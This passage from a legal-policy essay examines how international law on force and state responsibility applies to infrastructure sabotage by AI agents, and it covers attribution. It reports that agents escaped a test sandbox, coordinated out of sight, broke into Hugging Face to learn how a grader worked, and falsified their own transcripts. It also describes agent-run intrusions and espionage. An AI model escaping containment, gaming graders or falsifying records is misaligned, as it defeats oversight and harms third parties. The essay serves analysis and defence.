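# When AI Agents Sabotage Infrastructure: Attribution, the Armed-Attack Threshold and Deterrence

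## The rules on force and state responsibility, and how an AI agent can come to damage infrastructure

International law already has rules on when a state may use force and when it is responsible for harm to another state, and both apply to sabotage of infrastructure by AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction. Suppose an agent gets into the control computers of a city's waterworks and bursts the mains. Three hundred thousand people have no drinking water for a week, and a hospital has to close. The commands came from rented servers in a neighbouring country, and the model came from a company in a third. The neighbour's government denies any involvement and says that, as far as it knows, nobody intended the damage. The injured state's advisers must work out who ran the agent, whether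 a state is responsible, how serious the wrong is and what their government may lawfully do in return.

### What the Charter forbids and allows

The two most important provisions are in the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. Article 2(4) prohibits members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that allies may help defend the victim. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

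Article 2(4) of the UN Charter refers to "force" and Article 51 to an "armed attack", but the Charter defines neither term. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that "scale and effects" distinguish them from the rest. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to use force in self-defence. Most governments accept this, but the United States maintains that the two thresholds are the same (Haataja 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*).

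In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court held that these provisions cover "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (jus ad bellum is the law on resorting to force), Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) reviewed states' published views on cyber operations and found that every state that had addressed the question judged an operation by its consequences. By that reasoning, it should also not matter whether a person or an AI model chose the commands that burst the mains.

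The remaining rules come from customary law, which consists of the practices states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Custom requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, conditions that are not in Article 51. Many lawyers, including Haataja, hold that it also lets a state act just before an attack lands, when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". George Brandis, then Australia's Attorney-General, extended this to cyber operations, arguing that an attacker could launch one "in a split second". Only a few other governments have publicly taken a position on this.

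### The ladder of wrongs

The table ranks acts by seriousness, with armed attack as the most serious, and gives one infrastructure example for each level. The last column assumes that the injured state can show that another state was behind the act. The countermeasures in that column are non-forcible acts, otherwise unlawful, that a state takes to make the responsible state stop its wrong or repair it. Examples include suspending an air traffic treaty or disrupting the servers from which the sabotage came.

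| Rung | Example | What the injured state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | A state's agent surveys the public websites of a foreign grid operator and changes nothing | Protest, expel diplomats, end trade that no treaty protects |
| Breach of sovereignty | The agent disables controllers at a foreign water plant; engineers must replace them, but the taps keep running | All of the above, and countermeasures |
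| Forbidden intervention | The agent cuts a region's power every evening until the government drops a foreign policy | The same |
| Use of force | The agent wrecks the turbines of a power station | The same; on the majority view, still no force |
| Armed attack | The agent disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor, with serious damage and deaths | Necessary and proportionate force, alone or with allies |

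Two thresholds matter far more than the others. A state may respond with countermeasures once an act against it is unlawful, and with force once the act is an armed attack. Mistaking a breach of sovereignty for an intervention does little harm because the permitted responses are alike, but an adviser who mistakes a use of force for an armed attack may lead the government to break Article 2(4) itself.

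The injured state can go to the Security Council however serious or minor the harm. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, but this takes nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the suspected state is a permanent member or a close ally of one, the Council will do little.

A breach of sovereignty is the lowest of the legal wrongs and the least settled. Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory, and everyone agrees that it extends to the computers there. Governments disagree on whether a remote cyber operation can break a rule of sovereignty as such. In the UN talks that ran from 2021 to 2025, Austria, Brazil, France, Japan and others called sovereignty a binding rule in its own right. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a study of those talks for the UN's disarmament research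 institute, record that this view won no consensus and that Israel warned against using the talks to settle the question. The United Kingdom has long held that sovereignty is a principle from which other rules flow, not a separate rule. A French and a British adviser could therefore disagree on whether disabling the controllers in the water plant was illegal.

Intervention has a firmer definition, also from the Nicaragua judgment. It requires coercion, and its target must be a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. But international law has no definition of coercion. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, thought that the act must force a state to do something against its will or to refrain from doing something. A minority thought it enough that the act deprives the state of control over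 the matter, and Australia's published position is close to theirs. The difference matters for sabotage, because a blackout without a demand does not push a government towards any particular decision, but it does deprive the government of control over running the grid.

Governments have chosen clear-cut examples of an armed attack. The United Kingdom has named interference with a reactor that causes "widespread loss of life" and the disabling of air traffic control so that an airliner crashes. New Zealand's example is the reactor in the table. A week without drinking water would be much harder to classify.

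### When a state answers for an act

Every wrong on the ladder is committed by one state against another. Schmitt and Pakkam explain that the ban in Article 2(4) covers only acts attributable to a state, usually because its army or intelligence service carried them out, or because it instructed, directed or controlled the private people who did. (Whether a state may use force in self-defence against a private group is a separate and disputed question.) The general rules for attributing acts to a state are in the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a body of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law.

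The Articles set out what follows when a state breaches an obligation, but the obligations themselves come from elsewhere, such as the Charter. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it owes. The Commission also set out tests for state control over private groups, a short list of excuses, the duty to stop the wrongful act and make good the damage, and the conditions for countermeasures. If a pumping station is flooded and there is a suspect, an adviser will therefore use the Charter to identify the breach and the Articles to determine whether the suspect's conduct is attributable to a state.

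The International Law Commission adopted the articles on state responsibility in August 2001. The UN General Assembly took note of them, but states have never turned them into a treaty, so they bind only so far as they match customary law. Gronke and Steinbrecher treat the articles as largely reflecting that law, and several delegations in the UN talks, including Australia, Singapore and Thailand, relied on the same custom. Russia and Iran argued that only a new treaty could hold states accountable for what they do with computers. Theirs is a minority position, but they are among the states whose conduct an injured government is most likely to examine.

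### The Tallinn Manual and how far states follow it

In 2007 a wave of hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member. Government lawyers could not readily tell ministers whether this was force, or even an armed attack that would bring in the allies. Two years later NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, asked a group of international lawyers to answer the question. The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, covered only the gravest operations, those that amount to force or take place in war. Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, added everyday incidents below that level and covered sovereignty and state responsibility at length.

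CCDCOE's own account, *Tallinn Manual*, credits the 2017 edition to nineteen experts directed by Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, with Liis Vihul as managing editor. It adds that both editions represent only their authors' views, not those of NATO or any state, so the Manual is not legally binding. The 2017 group kept the first edition's rules on the use of force without any change of substance, and the rule prohibiting force closely follows the text of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

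Schmitt and Pakkam report that states tend to rely on the two expert groups' work in their published positions. Schmitt directed both groups, which may be a reason to discount this a little, but other evidence supports it. The Manual applies the Court's "scale and effects" test to cyber operations, and Haataja lists Finland, France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that do the same. States follow the Manual less consistently on sovereignty, as the British position shows. The Manual also has a gap that matters for AI agents. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, observe that its definitions mention software able to operate on its own, but that it does not discuss what that ability means for the law.

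A third edition is in preparation. CCDCOE began the revision in 2021 and, in its call for contributions, invited experts anywhere to propose changes reflecting what states had done since the last edition. Schmitt is again the director. In a University of Reading announcement, he gave states' new willingness to take public positions on the law as the reason for a new edition. Drafting was under way in June 2025, when two lawyers supplied material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). In 2026 Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of Schmitt's co-general editor, still described the project as ongoing. For now, advisers use the 2017 text.

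States' own published positions carry more weight, since only states make international law, but there are not many of them. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states, out of 193 UN members, that have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union and the European Union have each issued a common position as well, so many more governments have some view on record.

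These governments agree that the Charter applies to what states do with computers. Schmitt and Pakkam call this settled for the ban on force, and know of no state that says otherwise. Self-defence is less settled. In the UN talks, Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution, arguing that there was no agreement that a malicious use of computers could be an armed attack, and that saying so would invite escalation. The talks ended without agreed language on Article 51. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced them. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes it as inheriting the old divisions, along with a consensus rule that in practice gives any state a veto. An injured state is therefore unlikely to get new rules from the forum soon.

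The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, is often confused with these rules. It governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it or whether they had the right to. It has its own concept of "attack", which decides, for instance, when commanders must take precautions to spare civilians. Lawyers disagree on whether a cyber operation must break something physical to count as an attack in this sense, or whether disabling a system or destroying data is enough. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) describes this threshold as stubbornly unresolved. Whether a state has suffered an armed attack under Article 51 is a separate question.

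### Four origins of sabotage by an AI agent

Haataja treats autonomous software as a tool that people use, with no legal standing of its own. A court will not hold an agent responsible for a flood. Legal inquiry therefore focuses on the operator, meaning the person or body that set the agent running, and sometimes on the developer that made the model. A deviating agent is one that does something its operator neither ordered nor wanted. This section distinguishes four origins of sabotage.

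1. A state's agent does what the state ordered. This is an ordinary legal case, because the state has used a tool as it might have used a missile, and the work lies in proving it and in grading the damage.
2. A state's agent goes beyond its orders. This is harder because the state chose to act but did not choose the result, and lawyers disagree on how much intention matters.
3. A private developer's or criminal's agent escapes, or somebody misuses it. This is harder because no state may have acted at all, and a government then answers only if it controlled the people involved or failed to take reasonable steps against harm from its territory.
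4. Nobody controls the agent any longer. This is harder still because no one is left who can call it off, and any claim has to rest on what somebody did or neglected earlier.

The nearest precedent for an AI agent sabotaging infrastructure on a state's orders is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel. It ruined about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant had no outside connection, so the program had to work without anyone steering it. Stuxnet followed instructions that its developers had fixed beforehand, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps, but the legal position is much the same because in both cases people choose the target and the effect.

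In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Tsvetelina van Benthem gives a hypothetical example of a state's agent overstepping. A state uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. No such case between states has come to light, but private agents have already overstepped. Van Benthem lists several incidents from 2026, including one in which an agent of the American developer OpenAI got into an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

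Incidents like that cast some doubt on Haataja's 2024 account. He reasoned that autonomy is a form of control exercised in advance, since people set the goal and the software can only pursue it. His legal conclusion still holds, because an agent that breaks into a website nobody directed it to is still not a legal person. But his factual premise looks weaker, and that premise made it natural to infer an operator's wishes from an agent's conduct. An injured state that finds an agent in its waterworks can no longer assume that whoever launched it wanted it there.

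Any of the four may also have been hijacked. An outsider who takes over a state's or company's agent can use it against a third country, and at the waterworks the result looks the same as sabotage ordered by the owner. If the injured state retaliates against the owner, it strikes another victim of the same intruder.

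## What AI agents have done to industrial systems in tests and in real intrusions

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI agent damaging industrial equipment outside a laboratory. Agents have made such equipment move in tests, and at least one group of agents has broken into a government's networks with little human direction. People have also used AI to write tools for attacking the controllers of real plants.

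News reports often fail to distinguish between people using AI to write attack scripts, AI agents running intrusions, and agents causing damage, but the legal questions depend on these distinctions. A person who uses AI to write an attack script still picks the target and decides when to use the script, so the AI is only a tool. When an agent runs the intrusion, legal advisers have to ask which of its steps, if any, a person chose. If the agent also causes damage, they have to ask whether anyone intended it.

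### What the laboratory tests found

The strongest test result comes from Booz Allen, an American defence contractor. Townsend (2026) reported on 14 October, in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, that the company ran AI models through eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory and that the models met every objective. They navigated unfamiliar operational technology (OT), the computers and machines that run physical processes. They also adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

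The most widely repeated figure was "just over 16 minutes", the time the models took to reach the control network from a compromised point at the network's outer edge. It does not include the time needed to make that first compromise or to do any damage afterwards.

Wrecking a machine in service is also harder than moving one in a laboratory. Real plants have safety interlocks, which stop a machine before it is damaged or hurts its operators, and crews who may notice a strange reading and take over by hand. A perfect score in an isolated laboratory is good evidence that agents can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment, but much weaker evidence that they could get past an alert crew at a working plant.

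Booz Allen (2026) has also measured how well AI models attack an ordinary office network, the stage before an intruder reaches industrial systems. Its Cyber Weapon Index gives each model control of an attacking computer on a test network and uses the network's logs, rather than the model's own account, to score how far it gets. In the October update, which covers 30 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control of the network in every attempt. Every American frontier provider in the test restricts such use, and some models refused to attack. But the best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own machine, where no provider can screen or monitor it. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, up from a previous Chinese high of 47, while the best American model scored 86. A suspect can therefore have a capable agent without an account at an American laboratory.

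On 1 September, Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that in narrower tests Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that open valves and run pumps. Water utilities use the controllers that were tested. The tests concerned help for human attackers and the devices themselves, but a waterworks also has relief valves, alarms and staff that may stop a bad command from bursting a main.

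The other test, by the industrial security company Frenos, covered only planning. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 called for a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, but three others that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

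The models' scores varied so widely that the average is of little use to an adviser, who needs to know which model a suspect had. Frenos did not name the models. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software might have raised the scores. But the researchers supplied information about the targets that a real attacker would have to gather, and no plan had to work on a real machine. Frenos also sells security testing to the kind of company that the results would alarm.

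### Human attackers with AI help

The best official evidence of AI in real attacks on industrial systems is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued in August 2026 with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against American plants that rely on a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Energy, water, chemicals and food were among the sectors most affected. The agencies judged that AI had dramatically cut the skill and time needed for such tools.

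The agencies did not identify the attackers. They judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they reported no damage. People ran the campaign and used AI to write their tools, and the agencies described no autonomous agent. The attackers also changed data on controllers, possibly to test what they could do. If a state was behind the campaign, those changes could already be a breach of sovereignty, at least in the view of governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule.

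A Siemens spokesperson was less alarmed, telling TechCentral.ie that the company had seen neither increased attack levels nor unknown vulnerabilities in its industrial products. Both accounts can be true, because a poorly protected controller can be vulnerable without any new flaw. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, was more pessimistic than Siemens. In Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, he called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take little effort.

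The advisory came two weeks after attacks that did have physical effects. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian actors, according to Greig. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, August 2026).

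These attacks are easy to mistake for the work of AI, but the agencies did not link the AI-written scripts to any utility's loss of pressure. The August article connects the attacks to the advisory by noting that the script targeted a type of device that had played a key role in them, which does not establish that the attackers used the same tool. Two days before the advisory, CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese report on the summer's security conferences, noted that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers anyone could reach from the internet and had default or weak passwords, so breaking in did not require a frontier model.

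Even less is known about a British case. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, which did not affect the country's wider supply. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks, but he said the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. Whether AI played any role is also unknown.

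### Intrusions that agents ran

In the clearest case of agents running an intrusion, a group of them attacked Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, discovered the campaign after finding an archive of 1,395 files that the operation had left behind. According to Dream's figures, reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, up to eight agents worked in parallel during 12 waves of attack over about four days, compromising 85 government accounts and stealing more than 2,500 personnel records. Without a person directing each step, the agents changed approach when one route was blocked and checked their own findings.

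Accounts differ on what happened to the energy companies. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" at least seven of them, and CBINEWS counts them among the organisations breached. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that the attacker expanded to these companies, "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning a network means probing it for a way in. Dream's narrower account is more reliable because Dream had the files. The difference matters legally, since a scan that changes nothing would be at most an unfriendly act, whereas a break-in might breach sovereignty. The reported losses were records and accounts, with no reported damage to energy equipment.

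How far the agents acted alone is less certain than the headlines suggest. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* uses the word "fully", but Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and stressed how much careful adjustment such a system needs from a person before it works. CyberScoop compares it with the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, which also needed considerable human work. People chose the targets in both cases.

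Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without naming a state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. But the account of what the agents did by themselves rests on one company's reading of the recovered files. That company, Dream, sells to governments and could benefit from a frightening story, although the detail in the archive makes its account more credible. Its linguistic analysis pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator, which is weak evidence of who the operator was and weaker evidence that a government was involved.

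In January 2026 attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. According to Claw Times's summary of a May report by the industrial security company Dragos, Claude identified the utility's industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. This account is second-hand, and finding a control system is far short of damaging one. If it is right, though, an agent sent to steal billing records could reach the pump controls without its operator having planned it.

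OpenAI's agents made a comparable choice in July, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the Center for AI Safety, they were looking for information about how a test was graded.

### Why there is no confirmed case of damage

People have sabotaged industrial equipment by computer before, with Stuxnet and in the Ukrainian blackouts, but there is no confirmed case involving an AI agent. One possible reason is that agents capable of it are new. Booz Allen published its laboratory result only in October. It may also be that those who have such agents have had no reason to use them for sabotage, or have not dared to.

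A case may also have happened without anyone recognising it. A burst main looks the same whether a person or a model sent the command. Dream could describe the Taiwan agents in detail because it had their working files, but most victims will have no such records. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore only modest evidence that there have been none.

An agent might also do damage by accident. Industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack may interrupt them, as Sabin notes in the October article. So an agent that was only mapping a plant's network could stop a pump.

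Judging by the record, the first hypothesis for the city with the burst mains should be human attackers, perhaps with AI help. People have disrupted water systems before, and the summer's attacks needed little sophistication. Laboratory results make it plausible that an agent acted under orders. It is also possible, as the neighbour suggests, that nobody intended the damage, but there is no confirmed industrial precedent for this, and a government under suspicion has an obvious motive to claim it. The advisers should ask for the agent's records before giving that explanation much weight.

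### Sulmeyer's three limits

A week without water for a whole city would be far worse than anything reported from the American towns. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) examines whether AI makes damage on that scale more likely. Sulmeyer begins by noting that theorists, journalists and American officials have long expected cyberattacks to have broad and lasting effects on the states they hit, but the attacks have almost always been tactical, serving some limited purpose.

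He gives three reasons. Attackers have struggled to predict with confidence what their operations will do, have had to work through complex rules on classified information, and have lacked enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations, mainly by easing the shortage of experts, which he thinks has held attackers back most. He expects agents to affect the other two limits unevenly.

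Much of this year's evidence supports him on expertise. The US agencies described less skilled attackers producing working tools, and Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, said of the Taiwan campaign that the limit on such an operation "used to be people". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters whose work CBINEWS drew on that industrial systems had been protected partly by how few people understood them, and that an attacker can now have an agent learn them. A writer in Just Security goes further and imagines a single deployment doing the work of a whole organisation and moving through many energy providers at once without supervision.

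There is much less evidence that AI removes the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects. The Booz Allen models met their objectives in a laboratory, where people had set the objectives and could see the results. A planner who wants to cut off a city's water for a week, and no longer, has to predict how pumps, pipes, backup supplies and repair crews will behave together. The rules on classified information bind government agencies but not criminal groups, so the shortage of experts was probably the main obstacle for those groups. AI may therefore change more for private attackers than for the intelligence services usually associated with the phrase "strategic cyberattack".

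The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reaches a similar conclusion about states for a different reason. It argues that automation adds uncertainty to operations that already have plenty, and that state-sponsored hackers who rely on it will move faster but run a higher risk of getting caught or of something going wrong. On that view, the gains in efficiency probably do not make up for the losses in effectiveness. Sulmeyer's argument is about what attackers will be able to attempt, and this one is about how reliably those attempts will work, so both could be right. If so, there would be more attempts on water and power systems, and more of them would have effects the attackers had not planned.

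## Tracing an attack by AI agents to whoever ran them

Technical attribution means using evidence to identify the machines, people and organisations behind an attack. At the waterworks, investigators would trace the burst mains to the machines that sent the commands, those machines to the operator, and the operator to any government that sponsored the work. They can be certain about one step and guessing at the next, so an adviser should ask how confident they are at each. Even certain technical attribution doesn't settle whether the state is legally responsible, which depends on the Articles on State Responsibility.

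### From the damage to the machines

Engineers first have to establish that a command burst the mains, since old pipes also burst by themselves. They compare the controllers' settings with backups, read the logs on the plant's workstations and use network records to find the addresses that connected to the plant. Attackers usually pass through rented or hijacked computers, so the trail may lead through several machines whose owners know nothing about the attack.

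An agent can make this trail very long. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The events came from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and some were decoys. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze the log in hours, which would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Few town water utilities will have such a model ready when they are attacked.

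### From the machines to the operator

Investigators have usually recognised operators by their habits. Hacking groups reuse tools and servers, repeat the same mistakes in the same language and work regular office hours. An agent weakens most of these clues. It can work through the night and on public holidays, and it can write its notes in whatever language the operator wants investigators to find.

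Technique has also become a poorer guide to who is behind an attack. For *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers had AI agents imitate particular advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, usually state-linked hacking groups. The paper argues that when different attackers work through the same agents, the early stages of their attacks come to look alike. Skill no longer points to a state either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have taken many skilled people. After Stuxnet, analysts could argue that only a state had the means to carry out the attack, but that kind of argument is now much weaker.

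Agents leave some clues when they attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that an attacking agent runs into while pursuing its goal, and uses the agent's reactions to infer which model is driving it and which software surrounds the model. When agents were told to conceal themselves, the names they gave became less reliable, but their writing still helped to identify the models. Investigators who identify the model still won't know who ran the agent, because thousands of customers may use the same model, but they will know which company to ask.

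The AI provider may hold the best evidence of who ran an agent: the account, the payment details and the instructions. Victims cannot see any of this, so they lack the link between an agent's observed behaviour and the account responsible for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls making this connection "agent attribution". Even a correct match to an account can mislead. In one criminal case reported by Anthropic, attackers used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account led to another victim.

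If the operator downloaded a model and ran it on a private machine, no company has logs, so investigators need the machine itself. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw's session records often let an examiner trace an action back to a user's message, a scheduled trigger or the agent's own earlier reasoning. At the waterworks, such records could settle whether anybody ordered the damage, but the police would have to find the machine, probably abroad, before its owner wiped it.

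The number of agents also reveals little about how many people are involved. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents where 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts.

### From the operator to a sponsor

Investigators link an operator to a government by looking for payments, orders, shared servers and targets that only that government would want. Intelligence services also use informers and intercepted messages. AI agents change this step least, although an operation that needs fewer people also has fewer people who might talk.

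Anthropic's September 2026 account of a Russian espionage campaign relies on this older kind of evidence. One operator spoke Russian, the targets included Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and the activity matched what others had published about Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators had automated much of the campaign but still chose whom to spy on themselves, and their choices revealed a good deal about who they were. Sabotage may offer less of this evidence, because many governments and criminals could want to cut off a city's water, and a single attack doesn't show a pattern of targets.

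### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and closed the test off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, in a timeline quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

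Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible and had told the police, but it did not know which model the system used. It thought someone had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a downloaded one. Both guesses were wrong, because the models were running inside their maker's own laboratory.

The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their own research systems, which they did not connect with the news. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intruder in its systems took them, and its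 records also contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged agents probing the internal network during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

It took longer to establish why the agents attacked than who had run them. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been after the test's solutions. The independent evaluator METR then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different explanation. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board,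 and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to read them, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. A more serious problem for anyone relying on logs is that the agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified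 passages, all of them small. An honest operator can therefore hand over false records without knowing it.

### The campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent ten days tracing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to infiltrate roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, a handful of which succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate.

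Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not publish the evidence. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, though he said he could not disclose everything. He said the servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

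The attackers' Chinese office hours are weak evidence, and the pattern showed only because people still had to approve some steps. Fewer approvals would have made it harder to see. Anyone who wanted to frame China could also have worked Chinese hours, though faking an overlap with servers used by earlier groups would have been harder. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen.

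The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other victims recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with a warning about Chinese espionage published by the American cybersecurity agency and partner agencies around the world. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking groups, used the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". An outside government that hasn't seen the unpublished evidence would be wise to be equally cautious.

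### A foreign utility and a silent developer

In both cases an AI company held the key records. OpenAI was itself the operator, so it could match its files against the victim's and admit what had happened. Anthropic was only the supplier, so it could see in its logs what the attackers did but had to infer who employed them. The Hugging Face attribution is therefore much stronger, and it did not require a judgement about any government.

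If the victim had instead been a water utility in another country, and OpenAI had kept quiet, the utility's investigators would have found thousands of coordinated actions, relays in the accounts of uninvolved companies and the name of a server belonging to an American AI developer. They might have suspected the United States, or someone who had hijacked OpenAI's systems. The intrusion would have looked like preparation for sabotage. The investigators would hardly have guessed that the intruders wanted to know how an exam was marked, because the evidence of that motive was in OpenAI's transcripts. If the US government had truthfully denied all knowledge of the intrusion, few people in the injured country would have believed it.

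OpenAI might have stayed silent simply because it didn't know its agents were involved. Its staff took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise this, even though they could compare the announcement with their own findings. If a utility hid its breach, they would have nothing to compare. So an injured government should promptly send the traces to the companies and governments they point to, and ask them to check and preserve their logs. Because this may warn a guilty operator, the government should first copy whatever evidence it can reach. If a developer abroad refuses, the injured state has no power to search the company and must rely on that country's police and courts.

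### How much proof international law requires

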